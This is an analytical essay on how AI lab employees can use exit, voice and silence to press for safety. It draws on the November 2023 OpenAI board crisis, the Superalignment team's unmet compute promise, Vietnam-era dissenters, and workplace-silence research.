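Anna is silent because she is content, Ben because he is powerless, and Chloe because she got what she wanted without asking. An outsider who sees only their silence can't tell which reason applies to whom, or whether a lab depends on its staff. Even a lab that would collapse without Ben can ignore him as long as he can't leave.

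An observer needs other evidence, such as what the managers decided or how staff behave when their options change. Few East Germans protested in the 1980s, so most observers thought their government was stable and could do without their support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Within months, crowds were protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. Clark and colleagues read this as evidence that the government had depended on its citizens. Gehlbach is more cautious, because protest also became less dangerous that year, when the Soviet Union did not intervene in Poland and Hungary.

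Public silence is even harder to interpret than the silence in the game, because managers rarely announce that they have given way to an internal complaint. A journalist therefore can't tell whether a silent employee wins every argument or has stopped arguing.

When everyone in the game has full information, nobody objects in vain. According to the article, real employees do because they don't know how much the organisation needs them. Ruth may object because she thinks the lab can't do without her, find out that it can, and leave. Managers can be mistaken too. If they aren't sure whether an employee would leave, someone who never could may win a concession by bluffing. Such employees should hide the fact that they can't leave, but a researcher who tells her manager that resigning would make a catastrophe more likely has revealed it.

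### What AI staff can bargain for

AI researchers meet both conditions better than most employees. In May 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff when they were threatening to leave in 2023, partly because he didn't want them "picked off by these recruiters" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to stop Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, from starting a new company or going to Google or Elon Musk's xAI.

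But whether a lab gives its staff what they ask for depends on what the request would cost, as well as on how much the lab needs them. Suppose a lab would pay up to $300 million to keep a team of ten. It would agree to raises that cost $50 million, but it would let the team go rather than accept a six-month delay that cost $2 billion, even though the ten people would be just as hard to replace.

Leaving is also a weaker remedy for someone worried about safety. A researcher who wants more money can get it from a rival, but one who wants the whole industry to slow down can't get that by changing employers, and may speed up the rival she joins. The public-evil argument can also make her threat to leave unconvincing, as it did Ruth's.

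Her employer can't slow the whole industry either. A board can quickly replace a chief executive, but it can only slow down its own company and hope that others follow. This is probably worth less to the researcher than a general slowdown, and could hurt the company more, since its rivals would carry on.

A company can more easily change its own political activity. In spring 2026 OpenAI employees objected to its links with Leading the Future, a political fund to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. An employee told Transformer that staff had pressed the global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting in May (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On June 1 the company published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported that another executive had previewed the post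 for employees.

That was a success for internal voice, though perhaps a limited one. Transformer reported that one of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which conflicts with the company's account. Managers may have published the post because they feared resignations, or because they had little to lose by publishing it.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The largest test of a threat to leave a frontier lab began on Friday 17 November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Brockman left with him. The four directors had voted unanimously, relying partly on a report by one of them, Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever's report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general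 intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas). Another director, Helen Toner, later testified that there was "no one single cause", and Fortune (2026) quoted her as mentioning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

Microsoft and many OpenAI employees had a lot of money at stake. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company, $10 billion of it that year, on terms that set a target return of $92 billion. The employees were waiting for a planned sale of some of their shares. By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new Microsoft company that could hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them.

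On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, according to Mobile World Live. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", and SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quoted their claim that Microsoft had promised positions for everyone.

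Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people signed at first, including several executives. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 staff (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, three days after he had voted to fire Altman.

The directors held out at first, but five days after the firing they voted to reinstate Altman, so almost no employees had to carry out the threat to quit. Three of the four directors who had removed him, including Toner and Sutskever, gave up their seats, though Sutskever remained at the company until May 2024. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others.

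The result fits the game closely. Microsoft's offer made leaving attractive, because employees could keep their colleagues, their chief executive and their work. OpenAI could hardly function with the 23 people who would remain. Signing was also fairly safe, since executives had signed and nobody could punish 747 people at once. And the board could grant the main demands by voting, which required the directors to give up their positions but didn't require the company to give up revenue.

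Toner's testimony supports this reading. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the staff's threats to leave much more credible. Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. Fortune (2023) also concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis.

The extended game implies that the directors would not have fired Altman if they had foreseen all this. They probably misjudged how staff would react, and they couldn't have been sure what Microsoft would do, since its offer came after their vote. The signatures were also an unreliable guide to who would leave, because Sutskever signed to save the company and others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. The board had to decide without knowing how many would really go.

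The staff's power is hard to judge from the crisis because investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Toner and Sutskever were also speaking more than two years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But they had been on the losing side in 2023 and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the staff's power.

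### Making the same threat for safety

Employees who used the same threat to try to slow AI development would lack several things that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, most importantly somewhere to go. Microsoft wanted those 747 people because they would carry on building the same technology. It would have had much less reason to hire them if they had insisted on building it more slowly, and few safety organisations could hire a whole company's staff.

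Safety-minded employees would also need nearly all their colleagues to agree. At OpenAI, people could sign the same letter whether or not they worried about catastrophe, since both groups might want Altman back or the company to survive. A demand for a slowdown would divide them. Later joint letters have drawn hundreds of signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed one in April 2026 on military uses of AI. They were a small part of Google's staff, whereas the 747 people who signed the OpenAI letter were almost the whole company.

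In 2023 the threat forced out directors whose complaints against Altman had included safety. Nadella testified that he proposed mostly general business leaders to replace them, because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". OpenAI later disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left. This doesn't show that the letter caused the disbanding, or that its signers were indifferent to safety. But AI staff can use their bargaining power for whatever most of them want, even if that weakens a safety-minded board.

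A threat to leave over safety is more likely to work when the demand is small and the people making it are hard to replace. Suppose a lab needs Ruth and thirty engineers to finish its next model, and they all say they will move to a rival that runs longer tests unless managers restore her six weeks of testing. Agreeing would delay the release by three weeks. Replacing thirty-one specialists would probably take months, so the managers would have good reason to give her the time.

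## What employees gain inside by staying quiet outside

Ruth could also take her complaint about testing time to a newspaper. She might keep her job, but her managers might stop inviting her to the meetings where they set release dates, and those meetings are her best chance of getting her six weeks back. Some safety researchers stay quiet outside their company because they think public silence preserves their influence inside it.

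### The trade-off as an inequality

As an illustration, suppose an employee who means to stay should speak publicly only if

G > I + P

where G is the expected good of the statement, I is the expected good of the internal influence it would cost her, and P is the personal cost, such as a lost promotion or a colder reception at lunch. Nobody can measure these precisely, so the inequality is a way to see what the decision depends on.

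Suppose restoring the six weeks is worth 100 points. Ruth thinks a newspaper interview would raise the chance of that by 5 percentage points, because legislators or customers might press the lab. G is therefore 5. She puts the harm to herself at 2. She also expects the interview to halve whatever chance she has of persuading her managers.

| | If Ruth has a lot of influence | If Ruth has little influence |
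|---|---|---|
| **Chance of persuading managers if she stays quiet** | 40% | 4% |
| **Chance after the interview** | 20% | 2% |
| **Influence lost (I)** | 20 | 2 |
| **Personal cost (P)** | 2 | 2 |
| **Total cost (I + P)** | 22 | 4 |
| **Good of the statement (G)** | 5 | 5 |
| **Better choice** | Stay quiet | Speak |

The columns differ only in her estimate of her own influence. With these numbers, staying quiet is the better choice only if her chance of persuading the managers is above 6%. If her real chance is 5% but she believes it is 10%, she will stay quiet when she ought to speak, and she may never find out that she was wrong.

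An employee who wants to stay has a motive to overestimate her influence inside the lab, and the evidence can mislead her too. She can easily mistake her managers' politeness for agreement. When they do what she asked, she can't tell whether they would have done it anyway. People also tend to notice their influence on colleagues more than their colleagues' influence on them, and not everyone can influence others more than they are influenced.

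Influence also does no good until somebody uses it. Suppose each year Ruth has a 30% chance of losing hers for an unrelated reason, such as a reorganisation or a new boss. She then has about a one-in-three chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) of still having it in three years. Saving it makes sense only if she expects a much better occasion to use it later.

How much good a statement does depends partly on who else makes one. Suppose each of twelve researchers would do 3 points of good by speaking alone but give up 5, so each sensibly stays quiet. If all twelve spoke together, legislators might take notice, and the statement might do 90 points of good while the researchers gave up 60 in total. Each researcher can therefore judge their own choice correctly, and the result can still be worse than if they had all agreed to speak.

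### Officials who doubted the Vietnam War

*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) described a government full of people making this calculation. Thomson had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He wanted to know how able, well-meaning officials had taken the United States into a disastrous war, and what had happened to those who doubted it.

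Part of Thomson's answer was the effectiveness trap. An official's most valuable asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections, and the worst thing colleagues could whisper about him was that he was beginning to lose it. To protect it he had to choose his fights, and he could always find a reason to give way on today's issue to be useful on a later one. Thomson saw this in senior officials as well as young ones. Even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure kept quiet because they did not want to lose their connection with power. The trap made officials speak less often and less clearly inside the government, and kept them from resigning and dissenting publicly.

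Some doubters did speak up, and their colleagues made them comfortable. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good for having fought for what was right, while the others felt good for having given the opposing view a full hearing, but the escalation continued. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed a sense of dignity and acceptance when his White House boss called him his "favorite dove".

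As public opposition grew, officials also decided that people with doubts were best suited to calm the critics. Thomson's senior East Asia colleague at the White House, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. The doubters were told to keep these people away from the busy policy-makers, who mostly had no doubts. In September 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

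Officials who kept quiet to stay influential could lose their influence just as the stakes rose. In the summer of 1964, Johnson asked his chief advisers for the widest possible range of options to consider after the election. According to Thomson, they converged on bombing North Vietnam and presented it alongside two alternatives that no president would choose. Thomson considered this the last and most important chance to get out of Vietnam, so it was when influence saved by staying quiet should have helped. But specialists had little say by then, because senior generalists took over an issue as it became more sensitive.

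This is only Thomson's account of colleagues he knew, and no one can test whether a few resignations in 1964 would have changed the war. He thought things might have got worse faster if Ball had said nothing or had left before the autumn of 1966.

Hirschman discussed Thomson's essay in the eighth chapter of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. The chapter is about the American fondness for exit, from the settlers who left Europe to the families who moved west, so it was puzzling that officials would not resign from a government whose war they opposed. He thought an official dissenter gave up more than he gained. Once everyone knows what the dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance. He can speak freely as long as he remains a member of the team, but he must give up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

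Hirschman explained that people accepted these terms because the United States government was so powerful that even a very small influence over it seemed worth having. Similarly, a 1% chance of changing a decision can look like a good reason for silence if the decision is important enough. But higher stakes also make a public statement more valuable. If the stakes are a hundred times higher, both G and I in the inequality are a hundred times larger, and only what the employee personally stands to lose becomes relatively smaller. High stakes are therefore a reason to care less about one's own career, but they don't favour working inside over speaking outside.

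### How far AI labs resemble Washington

Ruth could be in Ball's position. Her managers might give her ten minutes at every release meeting, thank her for saying that three weeks is too short, and go ahead with the release anyway. The meeting minutes would record that they had considered the risks. Most of her colleagues would envy her chance to speak, but it would not change the outcome.

Doubters inside AI labs may likewise reassure the labs' critics. A lab's safety researchers give talks and interviews about their work, and a legislator who hears a calm technical discussion may conclude that the problem is under control. If the researcher privately thinks the race to build these systems is reckless, the interview misleads the legislator even when every sentence in it is true. The researcher may not intend to mislead anyone, and may only be avoiding a subject the company's press office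 dislikes.

Safety researchers have more places to go than Lyndon Johnson's officials did, including independent organisations such as METR, so leaving harms their careers less. Thomson noted that an American official who resigned had nowhere to retreat to, unlike a British minister, who keeps a seat in parliament. Hirschman quoted a columnist who compared such officials with Anthony Eden and Duff Cooper, who resigned from Neville Chamberlain's cabinet in 1938 and explained why.

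The case for staying is also stronger at a lab than it was in the State Department because the work is different. Ball's advice was useful only if somebody took it, whereas a researcher who finds a better way to detect deception in a model has produced something useful even if the chief executive never listens to her opinions about release dates.

The case for public silence is weaker at AI labs than it was for George Ball during the Vietnam War. Americans could judge much of the war from daily newspaper coverage without Ball's help, but outsiders can't judge a model they have never seen. Johnson had also won an election, so his officials had a democratic reason to defer to him in public that a company's employees don't have.

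### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can test a model months before its public release, while there is still time to change it. She can also study how it works internally, which requires access to files that the company has good reason to guard. If she invents a better training method, she can help the engineers training the next model use it, whereas an outside researcher can only publish the method and hope that a lab adopts it.

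In a large company, different groups also make decisions about training, releases, security and lobbying, and they may have little to do with one another. An insider can learn which groups will listen. In a public debate in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind used this point to defend staying. On that view, engineers may be open to persuasion even if the press office is strict, because the press office's job is to protect the company's image.

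All this depends on managers' trust. They speak more freely in front of people who won't surprise them, and they may hold one researcher's statement against the whole safety team. The same researcher worried less about dismissal than about senior figures coming to see safety researchers as troublemakers. The researcher thought leaders at other labs had already noticed safety staff repeatedly leaving OpenAI and what many people took to be an attempted coup there. If so, a public statement can also hurt colleagues who never agreed to it and may be in the middle of persuading somebody.

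Silence is also easier to reverse, because an employee can speak next year with better evidence but can't take back what they say this year. And the public benefit of one more warning could be small. Nobel laureates and heads of labs have already called AI dangerous, and a legislator who ignored them may not be persuaded by an engineer she has never heard of.

These points justify public silence for some people, such as a senior researcher who regularly changes how the lab trains its models and has no new facts to give the public. For most employees, they are better reasons to stay at the lab than to keep quiet. An employee can write a better test without hiding their opinions, unless managers would take the work away from people who express them.

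Critics also doubt the value of the safety work itself. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against joining a lab to do only safety research, even though managers probably wouldn't force such people to build more powerful models. It argues that most of the labs' safety work enables further scaling, or gives the company an excuse for it, and leaves the hard problems of alignment unsolved. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. If this is right, an employee could be influential and useful at work and still have very little to weigh against the good of a public statement. But the objection needs checking project by project, since it applies more to instruction-following methods than to a test that could stop a release.

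### What internal pressure has changed

OpenAI's Superalignment team is an unusually clear case because the company's promise to it was public. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give the team's research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, so OpenAI had promised the team most of what it needed. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing several people who knew the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that his group had been struggling for computing power.

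The team had nearly all the advantages that are supposed to make quiet influence work. Sutskever was a founder and the chief scientist, and the team was only asking managers to do what they had already announced, but the request still failed. The wording of the promise may have made this easier. "Over four years" could mean 5% of the total each year or nearly everything in the last year, so managers could postpone each request without openly breaking their word. Outsiders couldn't check whether the promise was being kept until people began to leave and talk. If a researcher had said publicly in early 2024 that the team was short of computing power, outsiders would have had a specific claim to ask about while the company could still fix the problem.

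OpenAI's staff had more success with their objections to the political fund in 2026, but they were asking for something much easier for the company to grant. A blog post takes an afternoon to write, whereas giving computing power to alignment research leaves less for the next product.

The technology company Salesforce came under pressure from both insiders and outsiders when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called for the National Guard to be sent to San Francisco. Staff and former staff criticised him, and the investor Ron Conway resigned from the board of the company's philanthropic arm. Benioff apologised and withdrew the remark, according to Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift*. It is hard to say how much the staff contributed, and withdrawing a remark is an even smaller concession than a blog post.

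We can't estimate how often quiet pressure works from these few cases, because managers rarely announce their concessions. The cases do suggest that an employee should judge her influence by the requests she has won that were hard for the company to grant, because even ten easy concessions are weak evidence that managers would delay a release for her.

### The debate over taking a public stance

In 2025 two writers argued on an online forum that many safety-minded people at the labs would prefer an international ban on building superintelligence to the present race, and that anyone who does should say so publicly. The writers thought these employees could keep their jobs and even help their own lab compete, as long as they made clear that they would rather every lab stopped. They also wanted employees to press their labs to promise not to punish anyone for saying this. They urged people outside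 the labs to praise employees who speak up and to be sceptical of the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

Their argument was about common knowledge. Governments are unlikely to attempt an agreement that everyone assumes nobody wants. Their example was the United States, which kept building weapons during the Cold War while signalling clearly that it would accept a deal to reduce them. A lab employee who works hard and hides a wish to stop keeps building too, but without signalling support for a deal.

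Several lab employees replied, and they disagreed. One wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone seemed really bad, and that they wished the labs could coordinate to avoid it. An employee who builds more powerful models at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. They often said such things inside Anthropic and had not found that it hurt them, though they expected other labs to be less tolerant. An OpenAI employee opposed any ban or pause on AI in general, saying it would deprive people of the benefits, but would happily support a ban on dangerous superintelligence alone.

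The writers wanted the Google DeepMind researcher to call publicly for a ban, but the researcher declined. In the researcher's opinion, a ban had no realistic political chance, and a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy useful allies inside the lab. Writing an internal memo and getting colleagues to discuss it would be a less risky way to change a lab's culture. The researcher would have been surprised if more than about 50 of the labs' thousands of employees publicly asked for every lab to be shut down.

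Critics answered that even a dozen respected people at one lab could, by speaking publicly, make the opinion easier for others to express, and eventually for the lab's leaders. Elected officials sometimes ask why the researchers carry on as normal if they are so frightened. On this account, silence does harm by leading politicians to doubt a danger that the researchers believe in. Far more than 50 people later signed the July 2026 letter, but it contained no call for a halt, so the number of signatures doesn't settle who was right.

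The DeepMind researcher explained that companies let employees speak to journalists or on podcasts only if they trust them to be careful, and that press offices often require the right to edit a recording. An employee who kept saying inflammatory things would probably lose permission to give interviews, and would risk being fired only if they continued after that. The researcher conceded that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from a careful interview, but thought this real drawback was worth accepting. A critic replied that an employee who can't say in passing that the race is reckless should consider leaving and giving that as the reason. The critic was willing to assume that a first warning came from bureaucratic habit, and suggested using it to make senior managers state their policy.

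Both sides have a point about interviews, but only employees who give them face this problem, and most safety researchers have no public profile. An engineer who has never spoken to a journalist isn't misleading anyone by not mentioning the AI race, although she may still be withholding something useful.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind came to favor speaking publicly. While at OpenAI they had felt a vague fear of doing so, even during a period when they hardly minded whether they stayed or left. Looking back, they could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. They recommended looking for statements so reasonable that firing someone over them would make the company look plainly unjust, and the public would learn something important from the firing. In terms of the inequality, this means choosing statements for which I and P are small and G is large even if things go badly.

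Some people objected to the pressure as well as to the policy. One participant saw the proposed scepticism towards silent employees as an attempted threat. Another warned that once a community expects its members to make statements, it soon starts pushing them to say more than they believe. That would defeat the purpose, since an employee's warning is useful only if she would have kept quiet when she didn't believe it. Some people also had honest doubts about timing. One who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause had come to think it premature, and feared that early calls would use up support that governments would need later.

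### Refusing to cooperate

The debate was mostly about speech, but an employee can also stay and refuse particular tasks. *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025), by the political scientists Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling, compares speaking out with refusing work among people inside governments, during periods when elected governments were weakening democracy. The pillars are groups that a government relies on, such as civil servants, businesses and security forces. According to *About Non-Cooperation*, a summary by the campaign group Free DC, the study covered 35 cases between 1991 and 2021. Attempts to stop democratic decline succeeded 51.7% of the time with a civil resistance movement and 7.5% of the time without one. Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* also cites the 7.5% figure.

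The study measured how outside campaigners won over insiders and, separately, what insiders did once they had changed sides. The distinction matters when applying the results to lab employees. Quiet diplomacy and building relationships worked best for winning insiders over, and groups that campaigners approached mainly in this way moved towards defending democracy about 39% of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on protest against the group did worse than no campaign at all. Among insiders who had changed sides, refusing to cooperate succeeded about 67% of the time and verbal protest 33%, although protest of all kinds made up 57% of the 293 actions in the data.

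The finding about quiet outreach concerns activists who talk privately to officials, so it doesn't show that insiders do better by dissenting quietly. Its nearest equivalent here is a campaigner who has coffee with lab researchers instead of picketing their office. For insiders like Ruth, the relevant result is that those who refused to do something succeeded about twice as often as those who only objected.

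Pinckney and Trilling drew their cases at random from periods of decline, which is better than picking famous revolutions, but with only 35 cases, a different outcome in one would move an overall success rate by almost 3 percentage points. The 293 actions add less information than their number suggests, because many of them come from the same few crises. The figures are also correlations, and soldiers and civil servants may wait to refuse orders until the government already looks weak, in which case refusal would go with success without causing much of it. Protest against a government also usually concerns things that citizens can see for themselves. The study can't show how well it works to reveal something the public doesn't know, as an employee does by disclosing that a lab cut its safety tests in half.

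The effect of refusing work at a lab would depend on who else could do it. If Ruth's managers need her signature on the test report and she won't sign after three weeks of testing, they must find somebody else qualified, overrule her in writing or wait. An engineer who refuses to help train a model when forty others will do it has made a moral choice but hardly delayed anything. Refusal also shows commitment that an objection doesn't, because managers know the person who refuses has put her job at risk.

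*They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* discusses a plan in which employees refuse to make models more powerful and let the lab fire them, so that the public sees what the company punishes. One commenter objects that a lab would recognise the plan and leave the employee alone, perhaps with nothing important to do, until it could dismiss her for a reason that made her look bad. The commenter also doubts that staying on in this way is better than leaving, since many former lab employees have founded safety organisations with credibility and funding that their old jobs helped them get.

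Openly refusing a task is different from doing it badly on purpose. The Free DC page reproduces a list of nonviolent methods by the political scientist Gene Sharp that includes both selective refusal and deliberate inefficiency, and some of OpenAI's critics have urged its staff to stay and stop doing good work. Deliberately bad work seems a poor idea for a safety researcher. Managers who discover it will trust nobody on the team, and a deliberately botched test could miss a real danger. A researcher who asks for an instruction in writing, explains why she won't follow it and does the rest of her job well keeps much of her credibility.

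Insiders can refuse more effectively when they have help outside. Just Security's article on shifting loyalties distinguishes "binding" (working within an institution) from "breaking" with it. Members of the Ohio National Guard, for example, used encrypted group chats to discuss their unwillingness to take part in political deployments, while other people protested in public. Insiders can organise colleagues and gather information, while outsiders can draw attention and apply pressure. At a lab, one researcher might refuse to sign a report while a former colleague explains to a legislator why such reports need more than three weeks.

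### Deciding in advance when to speak

An employee who decides to stay quiet for now can end up staying quiet for good. Hammer (2025) adds "tactical silence", a form of waiting, to Hirschman's scheme and warns that putting off speaking can become a habit. Thomson and his colleagues got through 1965 and 1966 by telling themselves that peace talks must be six months away.

A written list of the events that would make her speak, left with a friend, guards against this best if each entry names something she can observe, a date and an action. Ruth's might read:

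- If the lab releases a model while a serious danger that my team reported remains unfixed, I will write to the board within a week. If the board has not acted a month later, I will say publicly that it happened.
- If managers ask me to sign a report on tests that we did not finish, I will refuse in writing.
- If testing time is still under five weeks on 1 December, I will say publicly that it is too short, without describing any model.

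The last entry matters because it takes effect on a set date, even if there is no crisis. Managers who cut testing time by a few days each quarter might never trigger the first two. She should also get legal advice on the wording before she needs to use it, since her contract may restrict what she can say.

She can test her estimate of her own influence in the same way. Suppose she believes she has a 40% chance of winning any important request. She writes down her next ten before making them, leaving out any that would be easy for the lab to grant, and loses all ten. If the requests are independent, this would happen about 0.6% of the time with a 40% chance of winning each one, and 54% of the time with a 6% chance, the point at which the conclusion of the earlier example reversed. Ten losses would therefore make her 40% estimate very hard to believe.

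The friend who holds Ruth's list should preferably not work at the lab or own its shares. The friend should ask her awkward questions from the day she writes it, including how surprised she would be if, two years from now, she had stopped pushing and was just getting along with everyone. If she wouldn't be very surprised, she should set earlier dates.

A list can't force her to act. She can decide that the danger wasn't serious after all, or that the board deserves another month, and sometimes she will be right. She also has to choose whether to show the list to her managers. If she does, it becomes a threat, and they may restore the testing time to avoid publicity or stop telling her what the tests found. If she keeps it private, they can't plan around it, but it can't deter them either. A reasonable compromise would be to tell them only about the date, since they control the testing schedule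 and can't hide it from the person who runs the tests.

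## Why people at work withhold concerns

Ruth's list is useful only if she still cares when one of the events on it happens. Some unhappy employees gradually stop trying instead of leaving or complaining. Hirschman's scheme didn't cover this, so in 1983 the management researcher Dan Farrell added a fourth response, neglect. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues describe neglect in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1988) as passively letting conditions get worse, for example by losing interest, arriving late, doing personal business during working hours or making more mistakes.

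A neglectful employee at a frontier lab might be a tester who used to write new tests for every model and now reruns last year's. She still delivers her reports on time, so her managers may think she is content. Public silence doesn't imply neglect, since a publicly silent employee can still work hard.

### Who leaves, speaks, waits or stops trying

Rusbult and colleagues sort the four responses by whether they are active and whether they help or harm the employee's relationship with the employer.

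| | Helps the relationship | Harms the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | Voice | Exit |
| **Passive** | Waiting | Neglect |

They call waiting "loyalty", meaning quietly hoping for improvement while supporting the company, whereas Hirschman's loyal member argues harder as things get worse. They also define "voice" broadly, to cover talking to a supervisor, going to a union and whistleblowing.

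The table covers only the employee and the employer, not the public. An engineer who neglects work on making models more powerful may slightly reduce the danger to the public, while a safety tester who neglects their work increases it.

The researchers expected three conditions to predict how people respond: their satisfaction before the problem arose, their investment in the job, and the quality of their alternatives. Investment means whatever they would lose by leaving, such as friends, seniority or a pension that is not yet theirs.

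In one study, 128 psychology students imagined working for a supervisor whose instructions had become arbitrary and inconsistent. Some read that they had an attractive job offer, others a poor one. On a nine-point scale, the attractive offer raised the average tendency to leave from 2.44 to 5.65. It raised the tendency to speak up much less, from 6.21 to 6.75.

The researchers then mailed questionnaires to 864 union members at a large communications company, and 473 replied. Those with good alternatives or a large investment in the job reported more voice. Together, the three conditions accounted for about a third of the variation between people in exit, but only 8% in voice and 2.5% in neglect. Someone's pay, friends and job offers therefore predict whether they will leave much better than whether they will speak up.

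Eighty students worked in a simulated newsroom for three sessions while the task got harder and the supervisor's comments got ruder. Each student then chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor.

| Memo | Students with a good alternative task | Students with a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks to transfer (exit)** | 16 | 8 |
| **Asks to discuss changes (voice)** | 11 | 12 |
| **Says the current task is best (waiting)** | 6 | 7 |
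| **Admits to losing enthusiasm (neglect)** | 7 | 13 |

A good alternative doubled the number of students who asked to leave but made no real difference to the number who asked for changes. Neglect was more common among students with a poor alternative, but the three studies combined showed no reliable link between neglect and the quality of the alternative.

Hirschman thought that people with nowhere else to go complain more, but in the exit, voice and loyalty game they keep quiet. The questionnaire results fit the game better, because people with better alternatives reported more voice. The memo results don't clearly support either view. However, the students had little at stake, and the researchers never observed what the real employees did.

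Investment encouraged voice mainly among people who had been satisfied with their jobs beforehand. Ruth, who liked the lab before the cuts, fits this description. Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, found a similar pattern in a 1979 survey of US federal employees, where satisfaction and investment were both associated with more voice and less neglect.

### People who have already decided to leave

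On Hirschman's curve, voice rises sharply when a loyal member starts to think about leaving and says so. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) tested a related idea. It treated loyalty as psychological attachment to an organisation and exit as psychological detachment from it, and examined how each affects whether employees suggest improvements to their superiors.

According to a reader's notes on *Psychological detachment and voice* (2012), employees with poor or abusive bosses were more inclined to leave, and those who intended to leave spoke up less. Emotional commitment to the organisation did not predict whether employees spoke up. Both results fit poorly with Hirschman's theory.

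The conflict is smaller than it looks. Hirschman was describing a threat to leave that managers know about. An employee who privately plans to leave is making no such threat, and she has little reason to improve an office she will soon be gone from. Being able to leave is also different from having decided to. A job offer gives Ruth the confidence to object to the testing cuts, but once she has accepted it, the cuts are no longer her problem.

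Catastrophic risk complicates this, because Ruth can't escape it by changing jobs. She may still care about the danger long after she stops caring about the company. If she is leaving soon, she also risks less by speaking publicly, since her managers will have less power over her. Coxon and Benton both spoke publicly around the time they left Anthropic. So people who are about to leave a lab may well write fewer memos to managers and be more willing to talk to a journalist.

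### What employees fear

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time business students who had full-time jobs, many in finance and consulting. Of these, 34 had kept quiet about an important concern, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up in their current jobs.

Most of the concerns people withheld were about ordinary matters. Fifteen people had kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and eleven about pay. Eight had withheld a concern about ethics or fairness. One man at a financial firm thought he had a moral duty to speak up for a colleague whose job was disappearing, but did nothing.

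| What they feared or expected | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer"** | 12 |
| **Damage to a relationship they relied on** | 11 |
| **That speaking would change nothing** | 10 |
| **Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion** | 9 |
| **Harm to somebody else** | 8 |

The order of these reasons means little, because each was given by only one more person than the next. But these people clearly feared more than dismissal. The researchers suggest one way a label alone can ruin someone's work. Colleagues start to distrust a "troublemaker" and hear her questions as attacks. They leave her out of discussions, and she then struggles to get their cooperation. Her performance suffers as a result, which seems to confirm the label.

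This chain is the researchers' speculation, based on what interviewees told them, but it explains how the effectiveness trap can work without a vindictive boss. The Google DeepMind researcher in the 2025 debate feared the same label, "troublemaker", for safety staff.

Thirteen people also attributed their silence to their inexperience or low rank. A new engineer at a lab may feel the same way, even if she has noticed something senior staff missed. Speaking up more often may not help her much, because Morrison's later review of research on voice describes evidence that high-status employees get the recognition even when low-status ones speak up more.

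The interviews can't show how common silence is. The researchers told the students beforehand that the study was about speaking up at work, so those who volunteered may have had more to say on the subject than other people.

### How silence spreads

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be careful from what happened to others. One woman had heard that a colleague who complained was told to expect nothing more, and concluded that she would get nowhere either.

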